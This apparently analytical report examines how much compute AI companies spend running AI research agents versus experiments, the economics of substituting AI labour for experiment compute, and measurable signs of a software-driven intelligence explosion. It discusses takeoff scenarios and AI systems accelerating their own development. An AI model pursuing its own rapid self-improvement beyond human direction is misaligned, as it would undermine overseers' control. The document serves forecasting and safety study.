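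The other check divides August's internal use by the 22 million hours agents ran. OpenAI's figures imply about $70 to $150 of use per agent-hour, which is close to the result for steady doubling and well below the $208 in the bottom row. The check is weaker evidence against the low paths, because Anthropic's agents may spend more time waiting, and a waiting agent uses few tokens. It also depends on the main platform handling most internal use. If other platforms handle a lot of it, the true value per agent-hour is lower than the table shows.

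Treating the list-price figures as costs would be misleading. On the steady path, September's internal use was worth $5.4 billion at list prices, which is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill for the month.

### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Anthropic's midpoint is about nine times OpenAI's, although these estimates put both companies' spending on development compute at about $2.5 billion a month. The agent counts show a similar gap. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday would mean about 1,800 agents running at a time for its research organisation of 1,700 people, compared with 30,000 on Anthropic's main platform.

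Timing explains some of the gap. The OpenAI figures are from mid-August and Anthropic's estimate is for September, and use at either company could double in a month. Differences in what each company counts probably explain another part. OpenAI's figures cover its research organisation. Anthropic's cover research and engineering on one platform, except for the dollar values, which cover the whole company. Anthropic may also count jobs that start automatically, such as reviews of new code. An agent that sits idle for hours may count as running at one company but not at the other.

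Anthropic may use agents much more than OpenAI does, but we can't tell from the published figures how much of the gap is real, and the ranges nearly meet at about 3 percent. Based on current estimates, running AI researchers probably took less than half of development compute at both companies in the late summer of 2026, and a very small share at OpenAI.

### Cheap agents and expensive experiments

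An agent's tokens can cost far less than the experiments it launches. At the midpoints for OpenAI, running an agent costs about $27 an hour, so eight hours cost a little over $200. In that time it might write the code for a new training method and start a test. A test that uses 512 H100 chips for three days would cost about $78,000 at the $2.12 per chip-hour used earlier for OpenAI's training runs, more than 350 times as much as the agent.

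A small test, such as a six-hour run on eight chips, costs about $100, which is less than running the agent that prepared it. An agent that launches only small tests could therefore cost more than its experiments. But if agents' experiments are as uneven in size as the logged runs for the speech model Moshi, a few large ones will account for most of the cost.

Agents and experiments also use chips differently. A company can serve many agents from the same chips, and an agent waiting for a result leaves them free for others, whereas an experiment occupies its chips until it ends. An agent monitoring a three-day run may read the log only occasionally, while the run uses hundreds of chips the whole time. OpenAI reports a notable rise between January and August in the tokens agents use for monitoring runs and for technical help, though high-level planning still accounts for a minimal fraction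 of the tokens.

The share of compute spent on agents can be a poor measure of their influence. An agent that uses 0.3 percent of a project's budget may decide how to use the other 99.7 percent, although at OpenAI people still choose which results to pursue.

Agents can also save experiment compute. OpenAI's staff say that agents are especially good at fixing problems in its research infrastructure, and one team that used to help researchers with their experiments has stopped holding office hours. If OpenAI loses a tenth of its compute to failed runs, as Moshi's developer did, and agents prevent a fifth of that waste, they save 2 percent of the compute, which is probably more than they use. A company could then give agents more compute and experiments less without running fewer useful tests.

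### Anthropic's claim that internal use compounds

Anthropic argues in its filing that the compute it uses internally is worth more than the immediate work it produces. Each version of Claude helps build the next, and the company believes that "the compute we devote to internal usage compounds these gains," as Rai quotes it. On this view, an hour of compute spent on agents improves the next model, which makes later agent work more productive, while selling that hour to a customer would bring in revenue only once.

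Anthropic's choices suggest it believes this. In September it used $2.1 billion of Claude internally, measured at customer prices and taking the midpoint of the estimate, though it probably could not have sold all of that at full price. The amendment also warns that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The definition comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

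But this is a stated belief, not a measurement, and it comes from a prospectus, which is written to sell shares. The output figures Rai reports are mostly about code. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Internal use grew 250-fold in eight months, so it has probably grown much faster than the amount of code. This could mean that each extra dollar of agent use now achieves less, or that agents have moved on to work that doesn't produce code, such as running experiments and auditing models for safety.

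Neither measure shows whether the next model arrived sooner or was better than it would have been without the agents. To show that the gains compound, Anthropic would have to demonstrate that the same amount of internal use speeds up research more with each new model. It could give similar research projects to teams using successive versions of Claude, with the same budget for agents and experiments, and compare how far they get. If the gains grew only when the experiment budget grew too, the agents would be useful, but the experiment budget would be limiting progress. OpenAI is more cautious about its own agents. It doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with their use, and says that compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

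## Judging whether experiment compute limits progress

Final training runs take a minority of development compute at every company for which an estimate exists, and much of the rest appears to go to experiments. This heavy spending suggests that companies don't already have all the experiment compute they want, but it doesn't establish that experiments are what holds back AI progress. Budget shares reflect only current prices and researchers, so they don't show how much experiments would limit progress if a company had a hundred times the research labour on the same chips, which no company has yet had.

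### What a budget share leaves open

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. Both sides of this dispute use one with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. Let *K* be experiment compute and *L* research labour, with today's amount of each set to 1. Research effort, *F*, is then:

*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The weight γ is compute's share of today's research budget, if the company spends that budget well. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

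Suppose a company spends equal amounts on experiments and researchers, so γ is 0.5. One percent more labour then adds about half a percent to its research effort, whatever σ is. A hundredfold increase in labour, with compute unchanged, gives very different results:

| σ | Research effort, compared with today | Ceiling, however much labour the company adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
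| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 2 | 30 times | None |

Three companies with these values of σ could have identical budgets today. The budget share therefore gives γ but not σ, which determines what happens when labour becomes abundant.

Company accounts give a rough value for γ. Epoch AI takes staff costs from the two Chinese developers' filings, which list $48 million for MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025 and $72 million for Z.ai in the first half of the year. Each company spent two and a half to three times as much on development compute. Excluding the estimated cost of final training runs, compute makes up about 70 percent of each company's combined spending on staff and development compute. The true value of γ could be higher, because the staff costs include people who do no research, or lower, because some of the compute generated data or sat idle. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on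 development compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on everything other than compute, but Epoch AI can't separate staff from the other costs in that second figure.

A weight of 0.7 makes extra labour less useful. With 100 times the labour, research effort rises 1.4-fold when σ is 0.5, 4-fold when it is 1 and 14-fold when it is 2.

Effort also has to turn into progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at the rate

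θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms so far and θ is a scaling constant. The number φ describes whether ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why duplication matters. Two factories can make twice as many goods, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy is mostly worthless. This would slow automated research even if chips were unlimited, so slow progress would not by itself prove that compute was scarce.

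Whitfill and Wu work out when progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips, once AI systems can replace human researchers and better algorithms let a company run more of them. When σ is above 1, progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, λ ÷ (1 − φ), are greater than 1. When σ equals 1, the returns must exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights and 3.3 with a compute weight of 0.7. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if φ is above 1. If φ were above 1, human researchers alone would be enough for runaway growth, which they find implausible.

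In practice, the threshold at σ = 1 is less sharp than this suggests. With σ at 0.95 and equal weights, the ceiling is about 500,000 times today's effort, so a company could go through what everyone would call a takeoff long before it got near that limit.

### Two estimates of σ from the same data

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They look at how companies change what they buy as prices change. If a company gets its research effort at the lowest cost, then:

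ln(*K* ÷ *L*) = σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute) + a constant

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If σ is 0.5, the company buys about three times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of its budget falls. If σ is 2, it buys a hundred times as much per researcher, and the share rises.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years listed for the four companies add up to 25. The pay data come from financial statements for most of DeepMind's years and three of OpenAI's. Whitfill and Wu fill in the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Headcounts include sales and operations staff. The price of compute is the rental rate for the chips each company probably used.

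The estimate of experiment compute is the weakest of the inputs. Whitfill and Wu take Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that went into released models and divide by three, because The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on "research" compute as on "training" compute in 2024. OpenAI's "training" figure must include some experiments, so the true ratio of experiment to training compute is probably far higher.

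Using the wrong ratio matters only if the factor by which it is wrong varies from year to year, because the constant in the equation absorbs a fixed factor. The ratio probably does change. At the Allen Institute for AI, preparation rose from about 0.7 to 4.6 GPU-hours per GPU-hour of final training in a single generation of models.

Whitfill and Wu estimate two versions of the model. In the first, research effort depends on the total amount of experiment compute. In the second, it depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, *E*:

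*E* = *x* × (experiment compute ÷ training compute)

Here *x* measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If they learn as much from a test at a thousandth of full size as from a full-size one, *x* is 1,000. In practice, the second version adds training compute to the regression as another explanatory variable.

The first version gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute substitute easily for each other. The second gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

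Both results come from companies spending a growing share of their budgets on computing over the decade. Computing became much cheaper relative to pay in that time, so the growing share suggests that companies were using it to replace other things. But the largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to pay. If the price that matters is that of such an experiment, the growing share suggests that companies can't do without the computing.

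Further tests moved the first estimate more than the second. Standard errors are in brackets:

| Sample or method | σ, total compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
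| Allowing for feedback between pay and compute use | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The results for the first version are less consistent than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout. Changing how they calculate compute prices lowers σ from above 1 to 0.89, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1.

The second version has a deeper problem, although it looks steadier. Experiment compute is always a third of training compute in these data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. If σ were zero, companies would need researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, and with a constant number of experiments they would have had no reason to hire. But OpenAI and DeepMind hired heavily in these years. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of experiment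 to training compute has changed.

They also point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ. The change would normally be evidence against the first version, but here experiment compute is measured as training compute divided by three, so adding training compute could change the estimate even if the first version were correct. These regressions can't settle whether σ is above or below 1.

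### The case for a tight limit

Erdil and Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that experiment compute tightly limits progress. Earlier Epoch AI work had found that a software-driven takeoff was about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input to progress, a condition they think is most likely false. Among the kinds of software they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year.

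As Erdil and Barnett say, this doesn't show how strongly progress depends on compute. Progress and compute could also have risen together because impressive results attracted money for chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that, because research labour and compute grew together, estimates of the returns to research effort may include gains that also needed more compute. If so, the returns would be lower with a fixed number of chips than they were in the past.

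Erdil and Barnett take their value of σ from a study of American manufacturing, which estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. They say this would be low enough to stop a takeoff before software efficiency improved tenfold. In the production function with equal weights, 100 times the labour would raise research effort 3.7-fold, and no amount of labour could raise it more than about 5-fold. They also note that decades of better programming tools have automated parts of research without a dramatic acceleration. But that is evidence about how research tasks depend on one another, and only weak evidence about how well labour can substitute for experiments.

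Erdil and Barnett call all this evidence low quality and can't rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research. They still treat a software-driven takeoff as unlikely by default. An estimate from manufacturing is a reasonable starting point when nothing better exists, but it should get little weight once there is evidence from AI itself.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) argues that much of the apparent improvement in algorithms may come from using a few good designs in ever larger training runs. His main example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. To match the performance of an older design, the LSTM, it needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. If most progress comes from designs whose advantage grows with scale, a company with a fixed number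 of chips can't get their full benefit, however many researchers it has.

This limit comes from the size of the final training run, not from a shortage of experiments. The comparison suggests that small experiments can be enough to find a good design. A single H100 could run the 10¹⁵-FLOP test in about a second at peak speed, and the Transformer was already six times as efficient at that scale. A slightly larger test would have shown its lead growing.

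Ho himself has doubts about the evidence. The underlying tests went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure of 20,000 extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude. AI systems had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. If better practice tasks are enough to improve a model, automated researchers could make many of them on existing chips.

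*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) tests small experiments more directly. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago added known improvements to a language model with about 165 million parameters and measured how much compute each one saved. Three improvements that work at any size together cut compute by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that large models need, saved no compute in training. The team concluded from the published literature that improvements that depend on scale can cut compute by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, and account for perhaps 99 percent of all past gains.

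That 99 percent depends heavily on one invention, since nearly all the scale-dependent improvements the team found were the Transformer and its derivatives. In the comparison Ho cites, the Transformer's advantage was already visible in very small tests. Multi-query attention isn't a clear example of an idea that takes large models to find either, because an engineer can calculate a memory saving without training anything. Josephson shows more convincingly that large models benefit most from these ideas than that researchers need large models to find them.

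The best argument that experiment compute limits progress may be a remark by Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5. According to Ho, Paino said that many software innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A company loses some progress when small tests miss good ideas, but approving bad ones creates more work, because the company still has to try every promising idea in a large run. With a hundred times as many researchers, it would have more promising ideas waiting for chips.

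### Davidson's reply

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson answers Erdil and Barnett by first working out what their σ implies. Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights on labour and compute, these values would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times its present speed, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible, and concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

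The ceiling depends on compute's weight as well as on σ:

| σ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling with a compute weight of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 6 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times | 35 times |

At the bottom of Davidson's range for σ, the more realistic weight lowers the ceiling from 32 to 6, which he would reject as implausible. He could keep the ceiling at 10 or more by raising σ to at least 0.87. But his range for σ would then follow from his judgement about the ceiling, so it is only as good as his reasons for thinking that abundant labour could speed up research more than tenfold.

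With equal weights and a thousand times the labour, research effort rises 10-fold when σ is 0.83 and 32-fold when it is 1. This difference appears sooner than he suggests, as he also says that values between 0.83 and 1 make little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude.

His most important argument is that better algorithms let experiments use less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. They can probably run more AI researchers too. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is, so if efficiency rises equally for both, the condition for a takeoff is that the returns to research effort exceed 1. Ho reports that published estimates of those returns fall on both sides of 1.

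The argument fails if useful experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest models. In Whitfill and Wu's measure, better algorithms improve the final run and the experiments equally, so their effect cancels out. With a fixed number of chips, the number of near-frontier experiments can then rise only if researchers learn to extrapolate further, which would raise *x*. The question for a takeoff is whether AI researchers could keep raising *x* as they improve. Whitfill and Wu hold *x* constant, and nobody has measured it.

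Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it did not. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute over that period, so the total number of near-frontier experiments that supply could support has fallen.

This is a good objection to the strongest version of the claim, but two things weaken it. First, a world total may not reflect what a leading company can do. OpenAI spent about a tenth of its development compute on final training runs in 2024. GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5 while OpenAI's total compute was growing several-fold, so the number of such experiments OpenAI could run probably rose. Second, Josephson points out that "small" experiments have grown in absolute terms, and at leading companies may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Experiments could not keep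 growing in this way on a fixed number of chips.

Davidson expects that if researchers were abundant, they would run smaller experiments, choose better ones and stop bad ones early. But current practice favors large runs. In the speech model project Moshi, a small minority of runs used most of the compute, so even a developer with few chips found large runs worthwhile. That may partly reflect a shortage of researchers, since busy researchers may run a big test when a clever small one would take longer to design. Stopping bad runs early would have saved Moshi little compute. Even eliminating its failed runs entirely would have freed only enough for about 11 percent more work.

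As evidence for the effect of better choices, Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best rather than its median employee. If they are right, a σ of 0.7 must be too low, because even with equal weights it allows at most a fivefold speed-up. With a compute weight of 0.7, σ would have to be at least 0.83. But these are eight people's guesses about a hypothetical company. They are also about better researchers, and having a great many average ones might help much less.

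Some of Davidson's other arguments mainly show how little the formula can establish. Economists have typically estimated σ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, so there is little basis for applying their estimates to a hundredfold or millionfold change. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a similar warning about models of research effort. This uncertainty should reduce confidence in a σ of 0.83 as much as in one of 0.7.

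Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms learn to organise production around whatever has become abundant. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. They may well be able to plan the change that quickly, but they would have to test whether it produced better models, and a large training run can take months.

Davidson's and Ho's forecasts overlap, although their arguments differ a great deal. Davidson puts the chance of a very large takeoff at 10 to 40 percent. He defines this as software improvements worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, within a year and without more hardware. Ho, who expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, gives about 15 percent to a very similar outcome.

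### What companies report about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe compute as a constraint on their progress, but neither distinguishes compute for experiments from compute for training and customer use. Both companies also compete hard for researchers. Their heavy spending on both compute and researchers suggests that more of either would still help, even without more of the other.

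OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. The number rose as researchers adopted its coding agent, Codex. That fits Davidson's argument, since agents may let each person run more experiments. But OpenAI's available compute also grew significantly over the period, and more compute would allow more experiments even without agents. The figure also leaves out people who ran no experiments, so it doesn't measure the output of the whole research organisation.

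The average size of an experiment would be more informative, but OpenAI doesn't publish it. If compute and experiments per researcher both doubled, the average experiment stayed the same size, and the extra chips could explain the whole increase in experiments. If the number of experiments grew much faster than compute, researchers must have been running smaller ones. The next step would be to check whether those smaller experiments improved OpenAI's models as much as the larger ones had.

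### OpenAI's restrictions in August 2026

In August 2026, new security rules forced OpenAI to move chips between research projects at short notice. On 7 August, the company restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments because preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

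These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the GPUs in this work fell from about a quarter before the restrictions to about a tenth one week later. The total number of GPUs fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models, and anecdotal reports from staff support this.

The episode shows that OpenAI's researchers had other uses ready for most of these chips, at least at a cost they were willing to accept. It is also weak evidence that experiments on models other than the newest are worth doing, which slightly supports Davidson's side. But the chips cost the same whether or not anyone uses them, so even low-value experiments would have been worth running.

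OpenAI's reallocation of compute doesn't show that experiment compute limits progress. The company moved compute from one group of models to another while the number of researchers and the total number of chips stayed roughly the same. That could happen with any σ, so the episode has no bearing on how well labour can replace compute. The figures also measure GPUs allocated, not what researchers learned from them, so the replacement experiments could have been almost as useful as the ones they displaced, or much less useful.

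The week before the restrictions was also unusual, because reinforcement learning had fallen sharply after the shutdown of 20 July while teams rebuilt their workflows. Work on other models may therefore have been recovering already, in which case the 85 percent overstates how much of the increase came from Astra's chips. Most of the compute for Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements, so some of the later drop may be due to those tests ending.

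## Working out which shifts a takeoff would bring

Cheaper AI labour would be a better test of σ than OpenAI's August restrictions, which left the amount of research labour about the same. When the same chips can do more research, a company has a reason to divide them differently, and the direction of the change depends on σ.

### Dividing chips between experiments and AI researchers

The formula below doesn't come from a published source. It applies the production function from the previous section to a company with a fixed amount of compute, *C*, and, for now, no human researchers. The company uses *E* for experiments of any size and *R* to run AI researchers. Each unit of compute spent on AI researchers provides *h* units of research labour, so *h* rises when models become better researchers or cheaper to run. With a weight *a* on experiments, research effort is:

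*F* = (*aE*^ρ + (1 − *a*)(*hR*)^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where *E* + *R* = *C* and ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

At the best split, the company would gain nothing by moving a chip-hour from one use to the other. An extra unit of compute must therefore add the same amount to research effort in both uses:

*aE*^(ρ − 1) = (1 − *a*) × *h*^ρ × *R*^(ρ − 1)

Solving for the ratio gives:

*R* ÷ *E* = ((1 − *a*) ÷ *a*)^σ × *h*^(σ − 1)

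A rise in *h* has two opposing effects. The company needs fewer chips to get the labour it already has, which frees some for experiments. But labour also takes less compute relative to experiments than it did before, so the company wants more of it. The first effect is larger when σ is below 1, the second is larger when σ is above 1, and they cancel when σ equals 1.

With *a* at 0.8, a tenfold rise in *h* gives:

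| σ | AI researchers' share of compute, *h* = 1 | Their share, *h* = 10 | Growth in research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 14% | 4-fold |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10-fold |
| 2 | 6% | 38% | 65-fold |

The company gets more research labour in every row, even where it spends less compute on it.

The starting shares differ because *a* equals the experiments' share of compute only when σ is 1. We can therefore learn little from a single measurement of the share unless we know *a*. The change in *R* ÷ *E* is more useful because it doesn't depend on *a*. If *h* rises tenfold, *R* ÷ *E* changes by a factor of 10^(σ − 1). Three companies, one for each value of σ, that all started with 20 percent of their compute on AI researchers would end up at 7, 20 and 71 percent.

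Anyone who knew both changes could calculate σ:

σ = 1 + ln(change in *R* ÷ *E*) ÷ ln(change in *h*)

For example, if AI researchers' share went from 10 to 20 percent while *h* rose tenfold, σ would be about 1.35. If *h* had risen a hundredfold instead, σ would be about 1.18. An outsider who knows that *h* rose, but not by how much, can still tell whether σ is above or below 1.

Measuring *h* is difficult. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposes a related measure called the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents at improving a system, counting the cost of tokens, experiment compute and human labour. METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A rising horizon would suggest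 that *h* is rising, but it wouldn't measure *h* alone because it includes the cost of experiments.

The formula also leaves out any fall in the compute each experiment needs. If better algorithms let each unit of compute run *m* times as many useful experiments, *h* ÷ *m* replaces *h*. An improvement that halves the compute needed for both agents and experiments then leaves the split unchanged, whatever σ is. If *m* grew faster than *h*, the predictions would reverse, and a σ below 1 would shift compute towards AI researchers. So the test works only if *h* grows faster than *m*. That seems likely while agents are still learning to do research, but it may not last through a takeoff.

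### Why the first rise says little

Real companies start with human researchers and almost no AI ones. To include them, suppose that people and AI researchers are interchangeable, and set *h* to 1 at the point where running an AI researcher first becomes worth the compute. Suppose also that the human researchers then provide labour worth a quarter as much as the company's experiments, which matches the 0.8 weight. AI researchers' share of compute is then:

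0.25 × (*h*^σ − 1) ÷ (*h* + 0.25 × *h*^σ)

The table gives this share, with the proportion of research labour that AI provides in brackets:

| σ | *h* = 2 | *h* = 4 | *h* = 10 | *h* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% (26%) | 6% (47%) | 5% (67%) | 2% (90%) |
| 1 | 10% (44%) | 15% (71%) | 18% (88%) | 20% (99%) |
| 2 | 25% (67%) | 47% (88%) | 71% (97%) | 96% (almost 100%) |

The share rises from zero in every row, because at first AI labour replaces human labour that used no chips. OpenAI's 100-fold increase could therefore happen even if experiments were a tight limit.

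The rows differ once AI does most of the work. With σ at 0.5, the share peaks when AI provides half the labour and then falls. With σ at 1 it levels off, and with σ at 2 it keeps rising until running AI researchers takes nearly all the compute. Watching whether the share keeps rising after AI has taken over most of the research would therefore help tell these cases apart.

A high enough level would also be evidence about σ. With σ at 0.5, the share could never exceed 6 percent with these weights, or 17 percent if human labour and experiments started out equally valuable, so a reliable figure of 30 percent would be hard to explain without a higher σ. The current range for Anthropic, 3 to 34 percent of development compute, is much too wide to support that inference.

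### What the formula leaves out

People and AI researchers aren't interchangeable while some tasks still need a person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this case, with compute doing the automated tasks and people doing the rest. Suppose AI provides nine units of research labour for every unit that people provide. Until AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the tasks that only people can do get less labour each than the automated ones, so it is best to put every person on them. Any extra AI labour would go to the automated tasks, which already have more labour each. A company might then stop adding AI researchers because it was short of people, which from outside would look the same as being short of experiments.

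The reverse error is also possible. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last task that needs people could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing measures of automation. If the AIs doing a company's research had been waiting for human direction, ending the wait would get more research from the same chips.

The formula also treats research labour as a single quantity, although a company can choose between many slow AI researchers and a few fast ones. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the takeoff scenario AI 2027, estimates this trade-off for a specialised chip that an AI company might have in 2027. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies of a large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Making each copy 30 times as fast reduces total output by 93 percent. A company that valued speed could therefore spend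 more compute on AI researchers and get less total work from them.

Speed matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which is about technology in general, considers a case in which progress eventually has to wait for experiments done in series, and additional researchers have almost nothing useful to do. In its equation for that case, the rate of progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from a thousand researchers to a million doubles the rate, but going from a million to a billion raises it by only half. Under such an equation, compute would move towards experiments even if researchers and experiments had once been easy to substitute for each other.

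Final training runs and data generation are missing as well. Both compete for the same chips, so AI researchers' share of all development compute could fall because a company started a large training run. Comparing AI researchers' compute only with that used for experiments avoids this problem, but outsiders would need a more detailed breakdown than any company has published.

### How large a share a takeoff might need

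In a separate calculation, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to raise research productivity for acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calibration, acceleration sustains itself if each one-point gain in the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Based on reports from engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been increasing.

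They also give a way to estimate this gain from a company's budget:

productivity gain per point = *q* × share of research spending that runs AI researchers

Here *q* measures how much a one-point improvement in the agents is worth compared with running more of them. Older studies imply a *q* of 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, reaching the 15 percent threshold would take about half of all research spending, including staff. At 0.15, it would take slightly more than the entire budget, so no split of the budget would reach the threshold.

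If σ is below 1, AI researchers' share of spending eventually falls as they improve, and each further improvement then does less to speed up research. If σ is above 1, their share grows and each improvement does more. With a constant share of 20 percent, the gain would be 3 to 6 percent per point, well below the threshold.

The threshold of half is only a rough guide. By the same formula, a 9 percent gain would mean that companies already spend 30 to 60 percent of their research budgets on running AI researchers, which is far above the estimate for OpenAI and probably above the one for Anthropic. Perhaps engineers overestimate how much agents help, *q* is too low, or companies haven't yet bought as much AI labour as would be worthwhile. The formula includes improvements in the agents but not the extra agents that cheaper inference would allow, and including those would lower the share needed.

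### Development against customer inference

Those who expect a software-driven takeoff predict that companies will move chips from serving customers to research as AI systems get better at doing it, because the gains compound. A company might even delay releasing its best model to use the chips internally. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal with customer inference because both grow when a company does, so a rise in internal use relative to customer use is better evidence of automation than a rise in internal use alone.

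Sceptics also have reason to expect a shift towards development. If experiments are scarce, plentiful research labour makes each one more valuable. In the production function with σ at 0.5 and a weight of 0.8 on compute, raising labour from today's level to an unlimited amount increases the marginal value of experiment compute by 56 percent. The company would want more chips for experiments and might take them from those that serve customers.

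A rising development share therefore doesn't on its own distinguish the two views. It would be evidence for a takeoff only if the increase went mainly to AI researchers or produced faster progress than a similar increase did in the past.

### Final runs against experiments

In a software-driven takeoff, better algorithms would bring the improvements that now come from larger training runs. Models could keep improving even if final training runs stayed the same size or shrank. Those runs would probably take up a smaller share of development compute as companies used more of it to search for better algorithms.

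Sceptics who think progress needs scale predict that final training runs will keep growing, but not necessarily that they will take a larger share of compute, because near-frontier experiments would have to grow too. By the measure in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, a company with a fixed number of chips could double the number of these experiments by halving its final run, though this would produce a smaller model.

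The size of final runs is therefore more informative than their share. If several generations of models improved at the usual pace or faster without any growth in final runs, the case that progress needs scale would be much weaker. A single model wouldn't be enough evidence, since a company may be using up improvements it discovered earlier with larger runs.

### Many small experiments against a few large ones

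If AI researchers can learn more from small tests, a company can keep running more experiments without adding chips. People who expect a takeoff predict that compute will move from large experiments to small ones, and that improvements found in small experiments will still work in full-sized models. The fast scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a huge number of parallel experiments on models that stay the same size or shrink. These experiments could run in many scattered data centres, so a company would have less need for a single giant one.

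Sceptics predict that most experiment compute will stay in large runs, because ideas that pass small tests will still need a large run to confirm them.

Counting experiments won't settle this. If small tests use a tenth of experiment compute, a company can double their number by moving another tenth to them, and we should expect any company with useful agents to run more of them. Better measures would be the share of experiment compute used for tests below, say, 1 percent of the size of a final run, and the proportion of ideas succeeding in those tests that also succeed at full size. A rise in both would seriously weaken the sceptics' case.

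What the experiments test also matters. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argues that pretraining is relatively hard for agents to improve, because it is slow and expensive to find out whether a change works at scale. Agents can cheaply test changes to prompts or to the software that surrounds a model. If companies shifted to small pretraining experiments and the gains carried over to large models, that would be much stronger evidence of a takeoff than a shift to small experiments on prompts, which would show only that agents do best where tests are cheap.

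### Faster progress on flat compute

The most direct sign of a software-driven takeoff would be progress that sped up while a company's compute stayed flat. Those who expect a takeoff predict that the acceleration would continue, because each better model would help find the next improvement. Sceptics predict that progress would slow, perhaps after an initial burst.

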